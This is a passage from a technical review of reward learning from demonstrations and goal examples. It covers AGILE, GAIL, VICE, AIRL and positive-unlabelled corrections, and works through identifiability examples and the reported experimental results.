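Żołna and colleagues, who include AGILE's first author, measured the harm in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". They used full demonstrations and a version of GAIL whose discriminator reads the instruction and judges whole episodes. In a diagnostic they call oracle filtering, they removed successful episodes from the negative examples using the environment's true reward. The agent never receives that reward, so any improvement must come from removing those episodes.

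They also tested a repair that needs no true reward. It pairs each of the agent's episodes with a different, randomly chosen instruction. An episode in which the agent walked to the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the red ball", so it can safely serve as a negative example whether or not the agent followed its original instruction. A second discriminator learns to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. The table gives success rates for the smallest sets of demonstrations, each one sixty-fourth the size of the set behavioural cloning needs to solve the task.

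| Task (demonstrations) | Cloning | GAIL | Oracle filtering | Swapped instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object (about 2,000) | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object by location (about 5,500) | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another (about 3,900) | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

False negatives account for nearly all of GAIL's failures in the first two tasks. In the third, swapping instructions did much better than a perfect filter, so something else also contributed to GAIL's failures. Bahdanau and colleagues themselves describe AGILE's filter as a heuristic, as do Żołna and colleagues. It depends on the discriminator's own ranking, which is not guaranteed to be right. Another approach treats the agent's states as unlabelled instead of wrong.

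### GridLU-Relations, where a checker existed

Bahdanau and colleagues first tested AGILE on a spatial-relations task, GridLU-Relations. A program could check whether each instruction had been carried out, so they could compare AGILE with agents trained on the true reward. The grid contains blocks in three shapes and three colours, and the agent can walk around, pick up a block and drop it elsewhere. Of the 990 instructions, 150 require the agent to go somewhere relative to a block, and 840 require it to place one block relative to another.

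AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. The strongest agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9%, but it needed the auxiliary task of predicting whether a reward was about to arrive. Plain A3C on the true reward learned more slowly than AGILE. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the discriminator's early mistakes made its reward easier to learn from than the true one. The true reward is zero until the arrangement is exactly right. In the first 20 million steps, the discriminator's false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on ρ, so the agent received rewards for partly correct attempts, and the standard rose as the discriminator improved.

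The best setting was ρ = 25%. With larger values, training started faster, but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps, as one would expect if false negatives build up while the agent improves. At ρ = 25%, the discriminator agreed with the checker on up to 99.5% of states, and its false-negative rate stayed below 3%. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ for each task. They could compare settings by success rate in this task because they had a checker.

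The discriminator needed many examples. With 8,000, the agent succeeded about 60% of the time, and the best performance required more than 100,000, or over a hundred per instruction. When the researchers held out a tenth of the instructions during training, the agent did as well on those as on the others. The held-out instructions combined words that appeared in the training instructions, and the default network had the grammar built in, with one module per word, nested in the same way as the instruction. A network that processed the instruction as a plain string of words still reached 97.5% when trained on all the instructions.

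Bahdanau and colleagues also tested whether the final discriminator still worked as a reward when the environment changed. After training, they made all red squares immovable. Nearly every instruction could still be carried out, but the agent now had to bring other blocks to the red squares. Its success rate on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the discriminator and trained the policy further on the rewards it gave, which raised the success rate to 69.3%.

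A flat discriminator, like GAIL's ideal one after convergence, could not have produced this gain. AGILE's discriminator retained a usable description of the goal that still applied when the physics changed. But the agent recovered only 17 of the 46 percentage points it had lost. Errors in the frozen reward may explain the rest, or the agent may have had trouble learning new routes. The test was also mild, since the grid, the blocks and the meaning of every instruction stayed the same.

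### GridLU-Arrangements, where people judged the results

The second task, GridLU-Arrangements, has no reward function and asks the agent to arrange blocks into shapes such as circles and snakes. Its 36 instructions consist of nine arrangement words, each used alone or with one of three colours. Bahdanau and colleagues trained AGILE on 100,000 goal states, about one in every 3,900 correct goal states. Half the episodes began with four blocks of one colour, and the other half added four blocks of a second colour, which the agent had to work around.

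Bahdanau and colleagues started ten training runs for each of the two levels and kept the ones whose policy earned the most reward from its own discriminator. The human judge accepted 58% of the 200 final states. The success rate was 92% with four blocks and 24% with eight. The researchers report that in the eight-block episodes the agent usually worked toward the right shape, but other blocks got in its way and it could not recover. This is plausible because an agent carrying a block can't enter an occupied cell. If so, the discriminator had learned the shapes and the policy was the weak part. But the researchers had no checker to measure the discriminator's accuracy on this task, so nobody knows how many failures began with a wrong reward.

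The result shows that an agent can learn to satisfy a human judge without a reward function, at least in the simple episodes. It is weaker evidence that the method works without any formal definition of success, because the program that generated the goal states contained part of such a definition. The program also spread its examples widely across the acceptable positions and orientations. People arranging blocks by hand might well put most of their snakes in the middle of the grid, which would give the discriminator little evidence that a snake in the corner counts. Bahdanau and colleagues propose that people could find or label images instead, which would take about 280 hours for 100,000 images at ten seconds each.

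### Learning from outcomes without instructions

In the same year as AGILE, *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which also learns from successful states but handles one task at a time and takes no instruction. VICE treats a goal as an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a robot standing in the right place, and uses the logarithm of that event's probability as the reward.

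The user has to say whether the event should happen at every step, at one particular time, or at least once, because examples of success don't settle this. Fu and colleagues showed that the choice matters by giving a simulated runner the same event probabilities under two of these settings. The runner's average distance from the target was about the same, 1.33 when the event was supposed to happen at every step and 1.35 when once was enough, but its closest approach was 2.01 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. AGILE makes the choice for the user by rewarding every step in an accepted state, which suits an L that should stay built.

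VICE writes its discriminator as

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

where π is the agent's current policy, whose probabilities are known, and p is the part the network learns. The reward, log D − log(1 − D), equals log p − log π. Even when D settles at ½ everywhere, p still varies with the state and action, so the learned part doesn't go flat. This is the special form used in AIRL.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a simpler method, a fixed classifier trained to separate successful states from those a random policy visits. They also trained an agent on the true reward, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside. The table shows the average final distance from the goal when the agent only had to reach it once.

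| Task (successful states provided) | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (1,000) | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot (500) | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing an object (10,000) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started three metres from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it ended up farther away than it began. VICE avoids this by adding the current policy's states to the negatives throughout training. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, offers VICE because an agent trained on a fixed classifier may find states that the classifier wrongly accepts. But *SERL* says VICE labels every state the policy visits as a failure, so successful states become false negatives, and VICE has no filter like AGILE's.

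VICE did better than training on the true reward in two of the three tasks, much as AGILE did better than plain A3C. Fu and colleagues attribute VICE's advantage to its learned reward, which rises gradually towards the goal. The advantage is clearer on the pushing task than on the four-legged robot, where results varied widely across only five runs.

### A rival test of AGILE

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) also learns a reward that depends on an instruction, but from ten demonstrations per task instead of goal states. The agent has to go to an object or room in a simulated house, or move an object from one place to another. The method, LC-RL, fits the reward using Ziebart's maximum-entropy approach and computes the best policy exactly at each step, which requires a complete map of each training house.

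"From Language to Goals", which introduces LC-RL, criticises AGILE because nothing guarantees that an agent trained from scratch on its discriminator in a new environment will behave like the expert. In the paper's own experiments, AGILE with ρ = 25% succeeded in 40.9% of the navigation tasks used for training and in none of the tasks that involved moving an object. LC-RL succeeded in 69.7% of the navigation tasks and 63.8% of the object-moving tasks.

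The rewards may explain little of this gap. AGILE had to learn by trial and error, while LC-RL used the exact solver. When Fu and colleagues trained a trial-and-error agent on LC-RL's finished reward, success on the training tasks fell from 66.9% with the solver to 8.0%. Even when the reward was fitted directly to the true one, a trial-and-error agent reached only 7.5%. An agent acting at random almost never completes these tasks, so it rarely receives the reward it needs to learn from.

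Fu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving GAIL the exact solver too. GAIL and LC-RL then tied at 66.9% on the training tasks. In houses that neither had seen, the agent succeeded in 28.3% of tasks with GAIL's discriminator and 36.4% with LC-RL's reward. This supports their claim that a discriminator transfers less well than a reward fitted by inverse reinforcement learning, although the GAIL in this test learned from demonstrations and had no filter for false negatives. LC-RL's rewards also had errors, and a common one was to reward the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

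Zhou and Small (2020) later used adversarial training for instructions as well, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*. They added a network that generates additional goals during training, and reported large gains on a dataset of instructions for navigating photographed buildings.

### What has followed

Methods that learn from successful states have an ambiguity in common, which Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, state exactly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a state solves the task is

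P(success | s) = P(s | success) · P(success) / P(s)

where P(s) is how often the person who provided the examples visits state s. The examples give only P(s | success). Suppose someone usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while a robot mostly handles the lower shelves. A method that fills in P(s) from the robot's own visits will conclude that the higher shelf is the better place. Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier methods, VICE among them, make this substitution without saying so. AGILE's discriminator also compares the examples with the agent's own visits.

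Their own method learns how likely each action is to lead to success later, without learning a reward first. In their experiments it did better than VICE and several imitation methods, and it learned to hammer in a nail, which none of the others managed. It produces no separate reward to inspect or reuse.

Sparse feedback remains a problem when agents learn from goal examples. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) attributes slow learning to poor exploration, because an agent that never comes near success gets no useful signal. To address this, it also gives the agent examples of simpler tasks to practise. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) similarly criticises earlier success classifiers for judging whether a state is successful rather than whether an action is likely to lead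 to success.

Some recent robotics work avoids false negatives by having people label failures too. In *PAKT* (2026), a person steers the robot before training begins and holds down a button whenever the task is complete, producing about 1,500 successful images and 3,000 unsuccessful ones per task. The failures deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted. The classifier trained on these images stays frozen while the policy trains. *RoboJev* (2026) also learns from labelled successes and failures, starting from a model already trained on images and text, but its developers haven't tested it as a reward for training a policy. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses a model already trained on images and text to judge whether the task is complete, without training it on any examples of the task.

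## How much of a reward can behaviour determine?

AGILE's frozen discriminator was still somewhat useful after the red squares became immovable, whereas GAIL's ideal discriminator ends up giving the same output for every input, so it provides no reward to use in a new environment. A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem, because even a complete and exact record of an expert's behaviour fits many reward functions, and some of them fail as soon as the environment changes.

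### Two buttons and two rooms

A building has two rooms, A and B, and a hall with two buttons. Button 1 sends the agent to room A and button 2 to room B. The only move from either room is back to the hall. The expert wants to be in room A, so the true reward is 1 for each step that begins there and 0 for every other step. The discount γ is 0.9, and the expert is soft-optimal with σ = 1. The agent reaches the room one step after pressing the button, so button 1 is worth 0.9 more than button 2, and the expert presses it e^0.9/(e^0.9 + 1) = 71% of the time.

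Even if we know how the building works and watch the expert for as long as we like, we learn only the figure of 71%.

If the expert were perfect instead of soft-optimal, it would always press button 1. A reward of zero everywhere would explain that, because it makes every policy equally good, and so would the true reward multiplied by any positive number. The soft-optimal model rules out the all-zero reward, since an expert with that reward would press each button half the time. Under this model, doubling the reward would raise the chance of pressing button 1 from 71% to 86%, but also doubling σ, which sets the expert's randomness, would bring it back to 71%. Behaviour therefore determines only the ratio of the reward to σ. Researchers usually set σ to 1.

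*Potential shaping* is harder to rule out. Take any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add its discounted change to the reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and E averages over its possible values. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy, so the differences between policies' returns do not change.

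In the building, let Φ be 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere. Then the reward for pressing button 1 rises from 0 to 0.9, and the reward for being in room A falls from 1 to 0. An expert with this new reward still presses button 1 in 71% of cases.

Now an electrician swaps the wires, so that button 1 leads to room B. An agent trained on the room reward switches to button 2 and still goes to room A 71% of the time, while one trained on the button reward keeps pressing button 1 and goes to room A only 29% of the time. The shaping terms no longer cancel, because they were right only for the old wiring. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses a nearly identical example to show why a reward that explains behaviour perfectly may not transfer.

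### What remains open after unlimited data

When the expert is soft-optimal and the dynamics and discount are known, two rewards over states and actions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of people's choices over time, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who stated it for reinforcement learning in 2021.

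The argument is short. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, including the entropy bonus. A soft-optimal policy with σ = 1 satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and by definition Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]. Together these give

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

The expert's behaviour determines the first term but not V. Any function V gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, and any two such rewards differ by shaping. More demonstrations make the estimate of log π more precise but do not narrow down V.

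*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that setting V = 0 makes the log-probability of the expert's action itself a reward. Behavioural cloning therefore solves the unrestricted problem. In the building, this reward is −0.34 for button 1 and −1.24 for button 2, which is the button reward with a constant subtracted in the hall.

The rewards that fit the behaviour make up the *feasible set*. In the building, it contains every reward that satisfies

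r(button 1) − r(button 2) + 0.9 · (r(A) − r(B)) = 0.9

This is one equation with four unknowns. A learner that must return one reward could average the rewards that satisfy it. For instance, if we start with independent normal priors with mean zero and equal spread for all four numbers, the average splits the credit between the button and the room. The table compares this average with the other rewards.

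| Reward | Button 1 | Button 2 | Room A | Room B | Goes to A, old wiring | Goes to A, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room reward (true) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 71% | 71% |
| Button reward | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 29% |
| Log-probability | −0.34 | −1.24 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 29% |
| Average | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 71% | 48% |

The average avoids the worst outcome, but after the swap it leaves the agent nearly indifferent between the rooms. It also depends on the starting distributions, which come from the researcher, not the expert.

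### What further assumptions buy

We can rule out the button reward by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Shaping must then change the reward in the hall by the same amount whichever button the agent presses, so Φ(A) and Φ(B) must be equal, and the gap of 1 between the two rooms is fixed.

The expert's behaviour still doesn't determine the reward for being in the hall. The agent spends every other step there whatever it does, so a reward of 5 for the hall would leave its behaviour unchanged. This does no harm when the wires are swapped. But in a building where the agent could also wait in the hall, a reward of 5 per step would make it mostly stand there. If the original building had allowed waiting, the expert's choices would have shown how the hall compares with the rooms, and the whole reward would have been determined up to a constant. In general, according to Kang, a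 state-only reward is determined up to a constant exactly when no potential except a constant one changes the reward equally for every action. Whether that holds depends on how the actions move the agent between states.

However, the assumption rules out intended rewards that depend on actions. A robot that slams every door on its way to the right place gets the same state-only reward as one that closes them gently, unless the state records the slamming.

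Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. The anchor is often the option of doing nothing, whose reward they set to zero or know from elsewhere. Once every state has an anchor, the data determine all the other rewards, including rewards that depend on actions. Kang stresses that an anchor is a normalisation and doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent.

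That is enough to explain behaviour in the original environment, but not for transfer. Each room in the building has only one action, leaving, so leaving must be the anchor there. Suppose a researcher follows the common convention of setting the anchors to zero, with button 2 as the anchor in the hall. The equation above then gives 0.9 for button 1, which is the button reward. For the reward to remain correct after rewiring, the anchor values must be true, which in this building requires already knowing what the rooms are worth.

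Watching the same expert in a second environment can replace some of this knowledge. After the swap, the expert presses button 2 71% of the time, which gives another equation:

r(button 1) − r(button 2) + 0.9 · (r(B) − r(A)) = −0.9

Adding the two equations shows that the buttons have equal rewards, and subtracting them shows that room A is worth 1 more than room B. This conclusion assumes that the expert's reward stayed the same and that the expert knew about the new wiring, but it doesn't require a state-only reward.

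A second expert in the original building can also help if the two experts share a reward but discount the future differently. An expert with γ = 0.5 would prefer button 1 by 0.5 instead of 0.9. A preference for the button itself would not shrink with γ, so the preference must come from the rooms. A second expert with the same reward and the same discount adds data but no new equation.

The hall's reward is still undetermined after we have seen both wirings. Another thousand recordings in either building wouldn't change that, but watching the expert in a single building with a place to wait would. An engineer who can choose where to watch the expert should therefore pick environments in which the remaining candidate rewards predict different behaviour.

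### AIRL

Engineers often have recordings from only one environment. AIRL is the best-known attempt to get a reusable reward from them, and it relies on the state-only assumption. Fu and colleagues write the discriminator as

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

As in VICE, π is the agent's current policy, and the agent's reward equals f − log π. Both g and h are learned functions. g is meant to become the reward, and h is meant to account for the shaping.

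When the agent matches the expert and the discriminator D settles at ½, exp f equals the expert's π(a|s), so f is the log-probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

In the building, f ends up at −0.34 for button 1, −1.24 for button 2 and 0 for leaving either room. The difference of 0.9 between the buttons can come only from γh(s′), so h(A) − h(B) = 0.9/0.9 = 1. Leaving has the same f in both rooms, so g(A) − g(B) must also be 1, which is the correct difference. If g could depend on the action, AIRL could equally well set h to zero and g to the log-probability, and its reward would fail after the swap.

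Kang shows that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant under four conditions, and that the guarantee fails if any one of them is missing.

- **State-only rewards.** The true reward and g both depend only on the state.
- **Deterministic dynamics.** Each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- **Coverage.** Every state can follow some other state or itself, and the states form a single linked group. Two states count as linked if both can follow the same state, directly or through a chain of such links. The two-button building fails this condition, because the hall and the rooms never follow the same state.
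- **Exact convergence.** The agent matches the expert perfectly, and the networks can represent the ideal discriminator.

The condition on dynamics matters because, if chance affects the next state, h(s′) varies with the outcome while log π(a|s) does not, so f usually can't equal log π for every outcome. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) replace h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the environment. Kang agrees that this removes the mismatch but points out that it doesn't make the reward unique.

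To see why, suppose there is a third room, C. Button 1 leads to room A or room C with equal probability, and button 2 always leads to room B. The expert's choices reveal how the average reward of A and C compares with the reward of B, but not how A compares with C. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for rooms A, B and C produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 0 and 1. This remains true if the agent can also wait in the hall, which links all four states, as long as the hall's reward is the same in both cases. Fu and colleagues' proof that state-only rewards transfer assumes that linked states must have equal potentials, but that follows only if the expert can choose between those states separately.

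AIRL's adversarial training adds no information about the reward. Kang notes that at convergence f encodes the expert's choice probabilities, which economists have long estimated directly. Recovering the reward from those probabilities relies on the assumption that it depends only on the state. Kang has a stake in this comparison because his lecture note also presents an anchor-based method he helped develop, but this doesn't affect the algebra.

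### The ant with disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in a single state. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. After they changed the transition probabilities, an agent trained on the learned reward did as well as one trained on the true reward. When g also depended on the action, the agent did only slightly better than a random policy.

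The best-known test uses a simulated four-legged "ant", with a policy trained to run forwards as the expert. AIRL learned a reward from the expert's demonstrations on the normal ant. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled the two front legs, so the old gait no longer worked, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy turned the ant to face the direction of travel and crawled with the hind legs, a movement that was not in any demonstration.

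| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Trajectory-based adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, transferred directly | −58.8 |

The result is good evidence that a learned reward can carry over to a changed body when the policy can't. But AIRL reached only about two fifths of the score achieved with the true reward, averaged over five runs. The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because GAIL's policy received no further training on the disabled ant.

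Two choices outside the theory probably helped. In these tests g was linear, which suits a task like running forwards and allows few odd rewards. Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on the agent's behaviour from the previous 20 rounds, to limit the kind of forgetting that Luo and colleagues later measured in GAIL.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811 for the expert. On the normal ant, it scored 1,239 with an unrestricted reward and 1,089 with a state-only one. An engineer who only wants to copy the expert in the original environment therefore has no reason to use the restriction.

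### Criticisms and defences of AIRL

Later researchers often found that AIRL imitated poorly and that its rewards transferred badly, and some questioned the proof. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) answer these criticisms by attributing the failures to the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL. Many of the disappointing results came from versions that used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only the current policy's data, and then using SAC to train the agent in the new environment.

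They tested this combination on three pairs of mazes, on the disabled ant and on an ant with legs twice the normal length. In all five tests it came close to SAC trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Rewards saved at several points late in training worked about equally well, so the result doesn't depend on exactly when training stopped. Some of the earlier failures therefore probably came from the choice of algorithm and not from AIRL's discriminator.

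Their explanation is less convincing. They derive an extra term in the reward learned with SAC, and this term depends on the expert's policy and therefore on the original environment. The term appears because they assume in the proof that the expert maximises reward alone, while SAC maximises reward plus entropy. AIRL assumes a soft-optimal expert, who also maximises reward plus entropy. For such an expert, the same term appears on both sides of the equation and cancels.

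In the follow-up *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) instead attribute the problem to the extra variance from learning with old data. They also propose a new condition for transfer to replace the linking condition. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, and I the identity matrix. They claim that, as the discount approaches 1, AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of P − I (its number of linearly independent rows) is one less than the number of states. Using random matrix theory, they show that large environments with randomly drawn transition probabilities almost always satisfy this condition.

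The two-button building is a counterexample. It has three states and P − I has rank 2, so it meets the rank condition, but the expert's behaviour still doesn't determine the hall's reward. The proof goes wrong when it averages over the expert's actions, because this drops the requirement that shaping change the reward equally for every action. It then solves the equations as if the learned and true rewards were already equal. So even if the rank condition is very likely to hold, AIRL's reward may not transfer. The experiments with PPO and SAC are still evidence for AIRL, but the researchers had a true reward to check the result against in all the mazes and ant tasks.

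### Recovering a reward by regression

If adversarial training adds no information, a simpler procedure should do as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes one, called GenPQR. The researcher first states a normalisation, which fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σₐ μ(a|s) · r(s, a) = g(s)

The weights μ and the averages g are the researcher's choice (this g is unrelated to AIRL's). An anchor action is the special case in which all the weight falls on one action. GenPQR then works in three steps:

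1. Estimate the expert's policy with an ordinary classifier and take log π(a|s).
2. Use regression to find Q, the long-run value of each action for an agent that follows μ afterwards and receives log π(a|s) − g(s) at each step.
3. Compute the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′|s) · Q(s, a′) + g(s), where the sum runs over all actions a′.

Under the soft-optimal model, exactly one reward fits both the behaviour and the normalisation, and these steps find it when the estimates are exact. The paper also proves error bounds for finite data, which separate errors in the estimated policy from errors in the estimated values. GenPQR needs neither of AIRL's first two conditions, because rewards may depend on actions and outcomes may be random.

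GenPQR needs a correct normalisation to recover the expert's reward. If we require the rewards in each state of the building to average zero, it returns 0.45 for button 1, −0.45 for button 2 and zero for the rooms. This reward meets our requirement but is not the expert's. It is another button reward, and it fails after the swap.

The normalisation can also come from data. A hospital, for example, may have records of how patients in each condition did under usual care, even if nobody recorded the outcome of each treatment decision. Suppose we have similar records for the building, with an average outcome of 1 in room A and 0 in room B and the hall. With these averages as g and the expert's policy as μ, GenPQR returns the true reward, including zero for both buttons. In an experiment with 20 actions, adding an independent sample of outcomes gave more accurate rewards than anchor-based methods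 that used behaviour alone. But when no reward has been written, someone first has to decide what counts as an outcome and measure it.

Some uses of a learned reward need no normalisation. The same paper proves that, for fixed dynamics and discount, every reward in the feasible set gives the same difference in value between any two policies. In the building, always pressing button 1 earns 4.74 more discounted reward than always pressing button 2, whether we use the room reward, the button reward or the log-probability. So if the expert is soft-optimal and we know its choice probabilities exactly, its behaviour is enough to rank every policy in the original environment, including policies the expert never followed.

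The guarantee no longer holds if the dynamics or the discount change, and it doesn't cover interpretations of the reward itself, such as reading a learned reward as an estimate of what a human observer would approve. We can't tell from the expert's behaviour alone whether the observer cares about the button or the room.

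## When does the learned reward match a human observer's judgement?

A discriminator returns one number for every input, and it is tempting to read that number as the chance that a person would approve. Bahdanau and colleagues describe AGILE's discriminator in nearly these terms, as a network that predicts whether a state is a goal state for the instruction. But D(x) is the probability that an input x came from the expert evidence, whereas the quantity we want is A(x), the probability that the observer would approve x. The two can be far apart, as in the invented example with 100 goal states, where D was only 0.17 for correct states that the agent had learned to reach. Reading D as an estimate of A depends on five assumptions:

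- The observer would approve of what is in the expert evidence.
- The evidence is a fair sample of what the observer would approve, and not just of the usual or easy cases.
- The training procedure allows for the agent's own successes instead of treating everything the agent does as bad.
- The observer and the model see the same relevant information.
- The observer's verdict depends only on what the model scores, whether that is a state, an action or a whole history.

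### Successes without a label

Statisticians have long dealt with unlabelled successes. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) gives the example of a database of over 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. Biologists add the proteins they know belong there, but nobody keeps a list of those that don't. Every other protein is *unlabelled*, including some that belong in the database. The agent's states in AGILE are unlabelled in the same sense.

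Elkan and Noto assume that someone has labelled a random selection of the positive cases in a single pool. Let q be the share of approved cases that have a label. An ordinary classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled cases learns g(x), the probability that x has a label. Only approved cases have labels, so

g(x) = A(x) · q, and therefore A(x) = g(x) / q

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 block arrangements, an observer would approve 400 of them, and someone has labelled 100 of those 400 at random. Then q is 100/400 = 0.25. An arrangement that every observer would approve gets g = 0.25, and one that half of them would approve gets g = 0.125. Dividing both values by q gives the correct 1 and 0.5. Without the correction, a threshold of 0.5 would reject all 1,000 arrangements, although the classifier ranks them correctly.

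Elkan and Noto estimate q by averaging g over labelled cases held out from training. In their demonstration, 20 such cases gave an estimate of 0.193, and the true value was 0.2. This estimate assumes that every labelled case is certain to be positive given its features. If observers disagree about some of the labelled arrangements, the average falls below q and the corrected approval rates come out too high.

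GAIL and AGILE collect the expert evidence and the agent's states separately, so they need another form of the correction. Let η be the share of the agent's stored states that the observer would approve, and assume that the examples are distributed like those approved states. For a discriminator trained without AGILE's filter, D/(1 − D) equals e/b, the ratio of a state's share of the examples to its share of the agent's states. Bayes' rule then gives

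A(x) = η · D(x) / (1 − D(x))

The table shows the value of D that corresponds to two levels of approval.

| Agent's states the observer would approve (η) | D for a state everyone approves | D for a state half approve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.51 | 0.34 |

AGILE gives a reward when D is above 0.5. Under these assumptions, this happens when a state's chance of approval, A(x), is above η, the share of the agent's states that are good. Early in training, when η is low, a small chance of approval is enough. When 95% of the agent's states are good, the chance must be above 95%. The same value of D can therefore correspond to very different chances of approval during training.

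We can't work out η, the share of the agent's states that are successes, from the two collections alone. Suppose the highest value of e/b is 1.25. The agent could be succeeding in 80% of its states, with the best ones certain of approval, or in 40%, with the best ones approved half the time. The discriminator is identical in both cases. Elkan and Noto cite a proof that η can't be identified when the two collections are separate.

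People could estimate η to within about seven percentage points by judging two hundred randomly chosen stored states. But η changes whenever the policy does, so they would have to repeat this during training.

### Correcting GAIL's discriminator

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, built this correction into the discriminator's loss. In the notation used here, they minimise

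η · (average over examples of −log D) + (average over agent's states of −log(1 − D)) − η · (average over examples of −log(1 − D))

The last two terms together estimate the loss on the agent's failures. The agent's states are a mixture of successes and failures, so subtracting the loss on a matching share of successes leaves the loss on failures. For each state, the best D is η · e/b, capped at 1. If the assumptions hold, this equals A(x). With a flexible network, the estimated loss on failures can become negative, which is impossible for a real loss, so Xu and Denil stop it from falling much below zero.

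The experiments tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. The discriminator received camera images, and the experts were programs trained on the true reward. All the methods did well on the walker. With the corrected loss, the arm came close to the expert at lifting. At stacking, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible performance.

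Xu and Denil also tested the discriminators on expert demonstrations kept out of training. As the agent improved, GAIL's discriminator increasingly rejected these demonstrations while still accepting the ones it had trained on. A human observer would have approved both. The corrected discriminator accepted all the held-out demonstrations throughout and still rejected held-out failures.

This is good evidence that treating the agent's states as unlabelled helps, but the method needs a value for η. Xu and Denil chose 0.5 by experiment and kept it fixed, although they point out that it should rise as the agent improves. The discriminator tended to reject everything at lower values and accept everything at higher ones. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same correction and also fixes η at 0.5.

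By the end of training, Xu and Denil's discriminator accepted about half of the agent's states, matching η, and they count this as correct. But the loss pushes that share towards η whatever the agent does, so the match isn't independent evidence that half of the states were good.

Even the right η doesn't help if the network can distinguish the agent's successes from the examples. With the 100 goal states, η is 0.5, and the best corrected D for each of the ten states the agent reaches is 0.5 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.1, which is lower than the original 0.17. The examples are a fair sample of all 100 goal states, but not of the ten the agent visits. If the network gives all 100 the same score, the corrected D is 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1, as it should be. The correction therefore depends on the network grouping successes together, which Xu and Denil acknowledge their loss leaves to the network.

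### A fair sample of what people approve

Random labelling is a strong assumption when people supply the examples. Suppose there are equally many acceptable snakes in the middle of the grid and in the corners, but people make or label 40% of those in the middle and only 10% of those in the corners. The average q is then 0.25. An observer would approve all of these snakes, but dividing by the average q gives an approval probability of 1.6 in the middle, which is impossible, and 0.4 in the corners, which is below the usual threshold.

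The classifier learns only the product of approval and the chance of a label, so a low score in the corner may mean that people dislike snakes there or just that they seldom make them there. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses this kind of bias. According to the paper, existing methods either estimate each positive case's chance of being labeled or make restrictive assumptions about how people choose what to label. The paper proposes a more general assumption, but some assumption is still necessary.

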